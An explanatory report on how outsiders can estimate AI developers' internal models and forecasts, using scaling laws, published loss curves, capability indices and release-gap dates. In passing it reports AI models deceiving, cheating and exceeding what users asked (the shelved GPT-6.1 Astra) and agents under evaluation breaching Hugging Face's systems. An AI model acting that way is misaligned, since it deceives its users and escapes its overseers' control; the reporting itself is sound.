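# How to estimate AI developers' private forecasts and training plans from outside

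## What developers know that outside assessors do not

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. Everyone else first sees a model when its developer releases it. By then, the developer's staff have usually worked with the model for some time, other teams are preparing its successor, and managers have booked computing capacity for that successor and formed a view of how good it will be. Outside forecasters lack this information, so they may predict that an AI system will arrive next year when a company is already running it internally.

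Assessors are people or organizations outside the developers who judge AI capabilities and risks for the public or for governments. The internal frontier is the most capable model a developer uses internally, released or not. The public frontier is the most capable model that outsiders can use or test. The release gap is the time between a model's first wide use inside the company and its public release. An outside estimate's lag is how far it is behind the internal frontier, measured in months or in points on a capability index.

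*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that "AI developers possess critical information about their AI systems that external stakeholders lack," such as what data went into a model, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. It adds that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any available to the public. Developers have some legitimate reasons to withhold information, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure, but withholding it can also hide the use of unlicensed data. Outsiders cannot easily find out by building a comparable model, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

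A United Nations panel warned in July 2026 that governments need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

### Who assesses AI from outside

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, synthesises existing research. Over 100 experts contribute to it, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The February 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed drafts, but reviewing a draft does not oblige a company to disclose what it knows about its unreleased models.

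A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members. The panel also works by synthesising research, and it has no right to inspect a developer's models or plans. Its first thematic brief covered a summer 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief came out in September, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), months after OpenAI's own staff could have started learning from the event.

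The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. These tests give a government access to a finished or nearly finished model, but they alone do not entitle it to the developer's training schedule or forecasts for the next model.

METR, a research nonprofit in California, also tests models itself, sometimes before release. It publishes a result once the model is public and METR trusts the estimate, so its staff can know a figure before the public does. METR has occasionally had deeper access. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers read a private version of a document that the public could read only with redactions. In the same months, they saw internal data at Anthropic, but the company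 kept most of the weightiest data out of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, works mainly from public information. Its staff test models on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), collect scores from independent leaderboards and developers' reports, and count chips and data centres. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI uses independent results as well as developers' own partly because developers may report only their most flattering scores.

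These bodies also rely on each other's work. Bengio and colleagues use a METR study of public models for the growth in what AI agents can do. If METR's public series lags behind developers' most capable internal models, an official report that cites it will lag too, and agreement between the two adds little evidence.

### How a model comes about

Work on a model begins with experiments in which researchers train small models to find out which changes to the data or the method deserve a full-scale run. Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies spend most of their computing budget on research and development. The experiments give the developer its earliest indication of how much better the next model could be. Outsiders learn of a new method when the company publishes it or another group finds it independently, and sometimes they never do.

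In pretraining, a model learns to predict text over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and the training compute of the biggest models had been growing about fivefold a year.

During the training run, engineers watch the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the fragment that comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln *p* over a large sample. A model that gave the right fragment a probability of one in eight every time would have a loss of ln 8, about 2.08. If the probability rose to one in four, the loss would fall to about 1.39. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, *e* raised to the power of the loss,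 so here it would fall from 8 to 4. Outsiders can try to estimate training compute from chips and electricity, but they seldom see the loss.

Developers next use reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding the model for doing tasks well, such as writing code that works. They alternate this training with internal tests until the results satisfy them, so they see the scores rise along the way, while the public normally gets only the final ones. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining and from extra computing when the model is used. An outsider who judges an upcoming model only by the size of its pretraining run will miss those gains.

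Next, or in parallel, employees begin to use the model. The developer then learns things that no benchmark shows, such as which jobs staff hand over to the model and whether projects finish sooner. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, lists some of the non-public evidence behind that report: internal tests of AI research ability, a survey of how staff used models, and monitoring for signs of AI R&D acceleration (the factor by which AI speeds up the development of AI). Outsiders get such findings in summary, if the company chooses to report them. Bengio and colleagues identify models in internal use as an area where the public knows especially little.

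Before releasing a model, the developer tests it for dangerous abilities and checks its safeguards, sometimes with outside testers. It usually publishes selected results on release day, and everyone else can start measuring the model only then. A METR evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks, and METR does not promise to cover every model. The version of its results page last updated on 8 May 2026 listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models for which it had no figure. After release, the developer keeps learning from usage records, which independent researchers can rarely obtain.

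### Scoring a model

Two measures carry most of the outside debate about the pace of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that a model's expected result on a benchmark depends on the model's capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D* and a slope α, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones:

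expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A statistical procedure finds the values that best fit all the published results together, and *C* is the model's ECI. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from 2025, has 150. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should get about 25% on it, one at 145 about 48%, and one at 150 about 72%. At 174 the formula gives more than 99%, so Epoch AI needs harder tests to tell the best models apart.

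Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Two days later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it had scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the current record. The score was five points above the previous high and higher than the earlier trend would have predicted. Because Epoch AI reported the score so quickly, nearly all of the public's delay in learning about the model came before its release. Anthropic had the means to foresee the jump. It has its own version of the index, AECI, which combines internal and external benchmarks according to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and it can score models that nobody outside the company has used.

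The other measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The figure measures how hard the tasks are, not how long GPT-5 works unattended, since agents usually finish much faster than people do.

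METR introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. By July 2026 the UN panel put the doubling time for the complexity of AI's tasks at four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). METR now calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure. One can try to convert ECI points into task lengths, since five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when Epoch AI launched the index, but nobody can be sure that the rate still holds.

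Private evidence can also lower estimates of how useful a model is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths from real work inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons that commentators had extrapolated from ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Much of that gap may come from the tasks, because METR's are self-contained, with success criteria a computer can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones. Still, a developer that watches its own staff at work may know that a model is less useful than its scores suggest. Outsiders learned of this gap only because the two companies published the figures.

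### Today's best model and the next one

An outside assessor may not know what a developer's best internal model can do today or what the developer expects of its successor. An assessor with access can find out the first by testing the model. One without access can estimate how long developers usually keep models in house before release, then adjust public models' scores for the progress normally made in that time. The assessor can check the adjusted scores once the model is released.

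No test can reveal what the next model will do, because nobody has finished building it. The relevant evidence is the developer's plans and early results: how much computing capacity it has reserved, when training starts, what its small experiments showed and what its staff forecast from them. Someone could know the training schedule without knowing how good today's model is, and a tester with full use of the developer's most advanced internal models might learn none of these plans or results. Even a leaked forecast would need a range around it because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge in a new model.

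The two are easy to confuse because most outside forecasts extrapolate trends, which means fitting a line or curve to past scores and extending it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight such curves by how well each predicts scores that were not used to fit it. The last data point on any such curve comes from a model that outsiders have already measured.

A forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra shows how far off an outside estimate can be. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra allowed for faster recent growth and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*,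 Cotra (2026) judged this forecast much too low because METR had estimated the newly released Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours.

Opus 4.6 came out within a month of the forecast, so Anthropic's staff were very probably already using it when Cotra wrote. Applying the old growth rate to 12 hours instead of five gives roughly 45 hours for the end of the year, which is above Cotra's 80th percentile. The 12-hour estimate is uncertain (METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours), but an outdated starting point could explain the whole error.

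To do better, an assessor has to estimate capabilities twelve months ahead from the evidence available outside the developer, giving a central figure and a range. Release dates help establish the starting point. Chip purchases, power contracts and securities filings help indicate how large the next training runs will be, and executives' dated predictions hint at what developers expect from those runs. Confidential access and legally required reports can in principle inform both the starting point and the forecast, as far as the developer or the law allows.

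## How developers forecast their next models

Developers use small training runs to predict how good their next pretrained model will be, and once the large run has begun, they also use its loss curve. They estimate how much the model can improve with further training by looking at internal benchmark scores and the gains that RL brought to earlier models. The forecast's date comes from a schedule of coming runs and the computing capacity for each.

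Developers publish little about which employees see what information about a coming model, but the division of work gives a fair idea. The pretraining team runs the small experiments and watches the loss, so it learns first whether a large run is going to plan. RL researchers and evaluation staff work with the model afterwards and see its scores rise. Infrastructure managers know the schedule, and the finance department knows the cost. Probably only senior research managers and executives see everything, and they decide what to tell other staff, the board and investors. An outsider who hears a rumour about a coming model should therefore ask what the source was likely to know. A member of the pretraining team could be right that the loss has dropped sharply without knowing how well the model will do office work after RL.

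Outsiders rarely see any of these inputs. Anthropic has shown METR some forecasts confidentially. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the public three measures, including how the company allocates its computing capacity. Outsiders cannot work out from the allocation alone when the next large run will start.

### Extrapolating from small runs

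Developers can forecast loss because it falls in a regular way. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, and colleagues at OpenAI and elsewhere found that a model's loss on test text falls as a power law in compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), as the podcast CoRecursive summarises the result. In a power law, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies a quantity by the same factor. Forecasters usually add a floor:

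L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b)

L(C) is the loss of a model trained with C operations. L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, because nobody can be certain what comes next in a text. The rest, aC^(−b), is the reducible part, where *a* sets its size and *b* sets how fast it shrinks as C grows.

A hypothetical developer trains three small models with 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP and measures losses of 2.70, 2.40 and 2.19. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.30. The second lowered it by 0.21, which is 0.7 times as much. If the pattern continues, the next two tenfold increases will lower it by 0.147 and 0.103, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP will have a loss of about 1.94. In the formula, L∞ is 1.7, the reducible part is 1.0 at 10^21 FLOP, and *b* is about 0.155, because 10^(−0.155) is 0.7.

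| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible part | Loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1.000 | 2.70 | measured |
| 10^22 | 0.700 | 2.40 | measured |
| 10^23 | 0.490 | 2.19 | measured |
| 10^24 | 0.343 | 2.04 | predicted |
| 10^25 | 0.240 | 1.94 | predicted |
| 10^26 | 0.168 | 1.87 | predicted |

The three small runs together use about 1% of the compute of the 10^25 run, so the developer can make its forecast before it commits most of the chips. If a run of 10^26 FLOP is scheduled to finish in April, the developer can expect a loss of about 1.87 that month. An outsider hasn't seen the curve and has to guess the compute and the date.

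Extrapolation magnifies small errors. Suppose a poorly chosen setting gives the third model a loss of 2.20 instead of 2.19. The second reduction is then 0.20 instead of 0.21, the estimated floor rises from 1.7 to 1.8, and the forecast for 10^25 FLOP becomes 1.98 instead of 1.94. On the original curve, a loss of 1.98 corresponds to about 2.6 times less compute. Developers can reduce such errors by training many more than three small models.

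The formula also holds only while the training method stays the same. When researchers improve the data or the model's design, they get a new curve and have to measure it with new small runs. An outsider who fitted a curve to last year's models could therefore have the wrong constants for this year's.

### The GPT-4 prediction

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, contains the best-known public example of such a forecast. The company's researchers predicted GPT-4's final loss on code from OpenAI's own codebase that was not in the training data. They trained smaller models in the same way as GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted those models' losses to a power law with a floor. They made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any results from it. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

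OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's coding ability, measured by how often it would solve the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python programming exercises. Pass rates are harder to extrapolate than loss, because small models solve almost nothing and their scores look flat. The researchers therefore took the negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged it over the problems, and fitted a power law to the result. As a hypothetical example, a small model might solve a problem in 1% of its attempts, which gives a negative logarithm of about 4.6. If this number falls by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute, the pass rate rises from 1% to 4%, then 10%, then 21%. The negative logarithm follows a steady trend, even though the pass rates could look like a sudden new ability on an ordinary chart.

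The small models in this test used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training ended. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The method cannot handle a problem that no small model ever solves, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. It is therefore least useful for entirely new abilities, which are often what an assessor most wants to know about.

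OpenAI acknowledged that it could not predict some abilities. One example was hindsight neglect, a task in which a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when someone made it, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, so extrapolating from their scores would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so OpenAI had made its forecast for the model and knew it was right at least seven months before the public read about it.

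### The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a series of the company's internal losses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models on this measure and use it in shared safety standards. He conceded that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

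GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The three models gave the right next fragment of text a geometric average probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, where that probability would be about 50%.

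*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. METR puts this ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

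OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased internal model, which METR left out of its fit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the internal model. This gives outsiders a rare measurement of a model ahead of the public ones, although it covers only pretraining.

The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the new rate and in nearly three years at the old one. OpenAI's staff could see during 2026 which rate applied, but outsiders found out in late November, about nine months after the change. The true delay was longer, because the chart places released models at their release dates and the staff knew each loss before then.

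Outsiders cannot reproduce OpenAI's forecast from the chart because its horizontal axis shows dates, not training compute. This means they cannot tell how much of the drop came from larger runs and how much from better methods. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same plot with training compute on that axis.

The pseudonymous LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years. In this account, the company fixed the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of research at once, when it had computing capacity to spare. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027,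 with AI itself contributing to the discoveries. OpenAI's small runs probably provide good evidence on who is right, while an outsider has to allow for both possibilities and forecast a much wider range.

Part of the pattern could also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the chart does not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text, introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well, with −ln *p* values that add up to 900 for each. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90, while one that splits it into 900 longer tokens has a loss of 1.00. Longer tokens would therefore make newer models look worse than they are, which could hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They would not explain the steep fall in 2026, two years later. The philosopher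 Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason is that Anthropic's had kept falling in earlier years, when OpenAI's was fairly flat.

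The levels of the two curves are not comparable because, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains, each company measures the loss on its own code. Repetitive code is easier to predict than varied code, so if one company reported a loss of 0.80 and the other 0.90, the difference could come entirely from the code. Kaplan considers only the slopes comparable. Even the slopes need some care, since the same improvement in a model can change the loss by different amounts on different text. Comparing each company's recent pace with its own earlier pace is safer.

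### How well loss predicts ability

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But developers release models that have also gone through RL, and loss does not measure what RL adds. Kaplan illustrates this with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures here come from oaoage, a Japanese news site that publishes AI-written articles. Lorica gives the same scores for GPT-4o and o3 and agrees that their losses were about equal.

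| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The last of the three Sonnets scored ten points above the first, but an outsider who had seen only their losses would have expected all three to be equally capable. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart, slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are on the public index. Lorica attributes much of this gain to RL.

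Loss helps predict scores when models have had similar post-training, but it is badly misleading when the post-training changes. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the large-scale RL that taught o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by ten points. At that ratio, the 0.002 drop in loss from GPT-4o to o3 would predict a gain of less than one point. Yet o3 scored 12 points higher than even GPT-4.5, which had a clearly lower loss.

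A developer therefore needs a separate forecast for RL. It can apply its latest RL methods to a pretrained model it already has, measure the gain, and assume that the next model will gain about as much. This forecast may be too low or too high, because a stronger pretrained model could learn more from the same training or have less left to learn, but it is based on a measured gain. Outsiders had almost nothing in the public curve up to late 2024 from which to measure the equivalent gain for o3.

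The timing of past accelerations is also consistent with this. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's ECI scores started to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat in that period. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have started large-scale RL later.

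In 2026 the mismatch at OpenAI reversed. The loss began to fall much faster, but neither ECI nor METR's capability index showed a break at that time, according to Techkoll. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation. Models differ in how well they use a long output, for instance to work through a problem before answering, and improving this skill can raise benchmark scores even if the pretrained model hardly improves. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from longer reasoning at first and more from pretraining later, while scores rose at a fairly steady rate. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its research notes get less review than its reports.

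If the explanation is right, an outsider who sees a steep drop in loss should not automatically steepen the ECI forecast by the same factor. Better pretraining may have replaced an older source of progress that was slowing down. It could also produce a larger gain later, once the developer applies its best RL to the new pretrained models. Staff who run those experiments can tell which is happening well before the scores become public.

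There is also no reliable way to predict particular abilities from a future loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki can say that groundbreaking mathematics began at about 0.76 because it has already happened. The expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation with no known case at that level, and it does not specify which abilities would appear.

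Published losses may also become less trustworthy if limits on AI development depend on them. Pachocki proposes common limits, based partly on perplexity, that developers would not cross until they understood and could monitor AI behaviour well enough. A company near such a limit would benefit from reporting a loss that understated its model's capabilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example. A very capable model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text that contains one. Auditors would notice this, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler versions to exist, and an unusual way of splitting text or an odd choice of training data might be hard to tell from ordinary research.

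### When internal forecasts were wrong

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called Orion during development, is the best-documented case of a developer expecting too much of its next model. According to a November 2024 report by the technology news site The Information, chief executive Sam Altman told staff in May 2024 that Orion would probably be significantly better than GPT-4, and that it already matched GPT-4 with only 20% of its training complete. By autumn, the site reported, some employees who had tried it found the improvement smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and on some tasks, such as coding, it was not reliably better than earlier models. When OpenAI released it in February 2025, Altman warned that it would not crush benchmarks.

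Most of the fall in loss comes early in a run, so matching the old model so early is less promising than it sounds. On the invented curve for the small runs, the last 80% of the compute in a 10^26 run lowers the loss by only about 0.05. OpenAI's later figures suggest that pretraining itself did not go badly. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, lower than GPT-4's, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, released in 2026, scores about the same as GPT-4.5. OpenAI's staff seem to have overestimated how much a lower loss would improve the finished model, compared with what RL could do with much less pretraining.

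Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor. An outsider who had assumed that training runs would keep growing would have overestimated the size of GPT-5's. By November 2024, anyone who had read about Orion's disappointing results had a reason to doubt that the growth would continue, but OpenAI's employees had that reason earlier.

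Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters at the launch of GPT-5.5 in 2026 that AI progress had been "surprisingly slow", according to tokenfeed, an anonymous and rather flippant news site. If the quotation is accurate, someone with one of the fullest views of OpenAI's results had expected faster progress. Pachocki also promised "pretty significant improvements" in the short term and "extremely significant" ones in the medium term. The much lower loss of GPT-6.2 later that year is consistent with this, but the prediction was hard to get wrong because it gave no number or date.

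Developers have also forecast too low. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a research preview, and staff members told Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review in 2023 that its popularity had surprised them. They knew the model well, since OpenAI had already offered similar ones to software developers, but they had underestimated how many people would want to use it as a simple chat page. Internal tests reveal little about public demand, so an outsider's guess about it may be as good as the developer's.

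These cases are too few to estimate a typical error, and they are not a fair sample. OpenAI published the GPT-4 prediction after it had come true, whereas the public learned of the early doubts about Orion from employees who spoke to reporters. A company whose loss forecast failed would have little reason to announce it. Still, the successful forecast covered loss and a narrow coding test under a fixed method, while the known misses were about what a finished model could do or how people would receive it. An assessor who learned a developer's private forecast could therefore narrow the range for the next model's loss a great deal, but should narrow the range for its abilities much less.

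## Measuring how far internal models are ahead of public ones

To adjust a trend based on public models to account for unreleased ones, an assessor needs to know how long developers usually keep a model internal before releasing it. Developers rarely state this, but an assessor can sometimes infer it from their risk reports, executives' remarks and system cards (published documents that report a model's test results).

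### Four dates for each model

For each major model, the assessor looks for the dates when pretraining ended, staff got wide access, the developer first published results, and the public got access. Which dates to use depends on the purpose.

| Date | Use it to judge | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining ended | when the developer could forecast the finished model from its actual loss | technical reports, executives' remarks |
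| Staff got wide access | what the company could do with the model, such as speeding up its own research | system cards, risk reports, leaks |
| First results published | when outsiders could have known how capable the model was | system cards, launch announcements |
| Public got access | when outsiders could test the model, build on it or misuse it | release notes for each country |

The release gap ends when the public gets access to a model. A forecaster who only wants to update a capability curve should instead measure the time from staff access to the first published results, because a published score adds a point to the curve even if nobody outside the company can use the model.

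Counting from the end of pretraining gives a longer period, but it overstates the developer's lead, because RL and safety work still lie ahead.

Many dates are known only as limits. If a company's report describes staff using a model on 15 July, they started on that day or earlier, so any gap calculated from 15 July is a minimum. Recording the date as "by 15 July" and the gap as "at least" that long is better than guessing the start date.

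Even an exact release gap gives only an average correction. Suppose a developer gives its staff a new model every three months and releases each one two months later. For two months out of every three, the staff's best model is one generation, or three months of progress, ahead of the public's, and for the remaining month both have the same model. The lag averages two months, the same as the release gap, but on any given day it is either zero or three months. An assessor writing just after a major release should therefore make a smaller correction than one writing just before the next.

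### The cases with usable dates

| Model | Pretraining ended | Staff access | First results | Public access | Measurable interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | unknown | March 2023 | March 2023 | about 7 months from pretraining to release |
| o1 | unknown | method existed by November 2023 | September 2024 | September 2024 | about 10 months from method to release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | unknown | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | none, selected partners only | 6 weeks from staff access to results |
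| Anthropic's "Model 2" | unknown | by 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | none planned | at least 30 days from staff access to results |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | unknown | before 28 September 2026 | summary of alignment tests, 28 September 2026 | none, release shelved | none |
| Anthropic's "research" Claude | unknown | by November 2026 | proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | none so far | none |

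In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck Shlegeris and Anders give GPT-4 and o1 as their big examples of capabilities that insiders knew about first. Shlegeris, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted the post. The ten-month lead for o1 starts in November 2023 with Q*, OpenAI's internal name for the work that led to o1. It measures how early insiders knew about the method, and OpenAI's staff probably had nothing as good as o1 at that point.

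Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* gives the most precise dates. Staff got an early version of the model on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic published results on 7 April, a gap of six weeks that Shlegeris rounds to one month. Early signs in training had suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. Throughout those six weeks, the most capable model in Anthropic's latest risk report was the weaker Claude Opus 4.6, so anyone who relied on the report had outdated information.

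On 14 August, Anthropic revealed that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Staff used this model, called Model 2, heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). It was noticeably better than Mythos 5 on many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic's risk report covers events only up to 15 July (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026), and Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. If staff had first received a model on 16 July, the public might not have learned of it until the next report, four to seven months later, unless Anthropic announced it separately.

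OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). No source gives the date staff first used it. But *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earlier in September, and that GPT-6.1 was expected to be a major improvement. OpenAI was therefore already testing a successor less than a month after the launch.

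Shelving a model may not keep its capabilities from the public for long. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. GPT-6.2 was out by 22 November, when OpenAI published the model's loss curve, less than eight weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1.

### Shlegeris's estimate of 2.5 months

Shlegeris's median guess is that the private information available to an employee of a frontier AI company is as useful as knowing today what an outsider will know in 2.5 months. Company employees whom Shlegeris asked gave a similar median, though nobody has done a proper survey.

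The outsider in this comparison is a well-connected researcher who hears rumours and often talks to company staff. An assessor who relies on published documents is probably further behind.

The estimate also covers much more than capabilities. Shlegeris thinks the most important private knowledge is about safety work, such as how companies train a model's character and deal with alignment problems. He ranks early knowledge of capabilities second and technical advances last, partly because models that anyone can download are not far behind and reveal a lot about how training works. One exception is that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a larger model and more data, before DeepMind published them. Because 2.5 months is a judgement about the value of information rather than a measured release gap, it would be a mistake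 to shift a capability curve by that amount.

Shlegeris doubts that employees still learn about capabilities much faster than outsiders do, because developers now face more competition. OpenAI could hold GPT-4 for seven months because it had a long lead. That lead has shrunk, and a company that holds back a finished model now risks losing customers to a rival. Employees also know little in advance about other developers' models. DeepSeek V3, from a Chinese company, was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies.

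OpenAI's behaviour in September 2026 partly supports this. Within weeks it launched GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Jackson reports that when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI gave up the release anyway, so competition alone did not determine whether it released the model.

### The hidden-frontier argument

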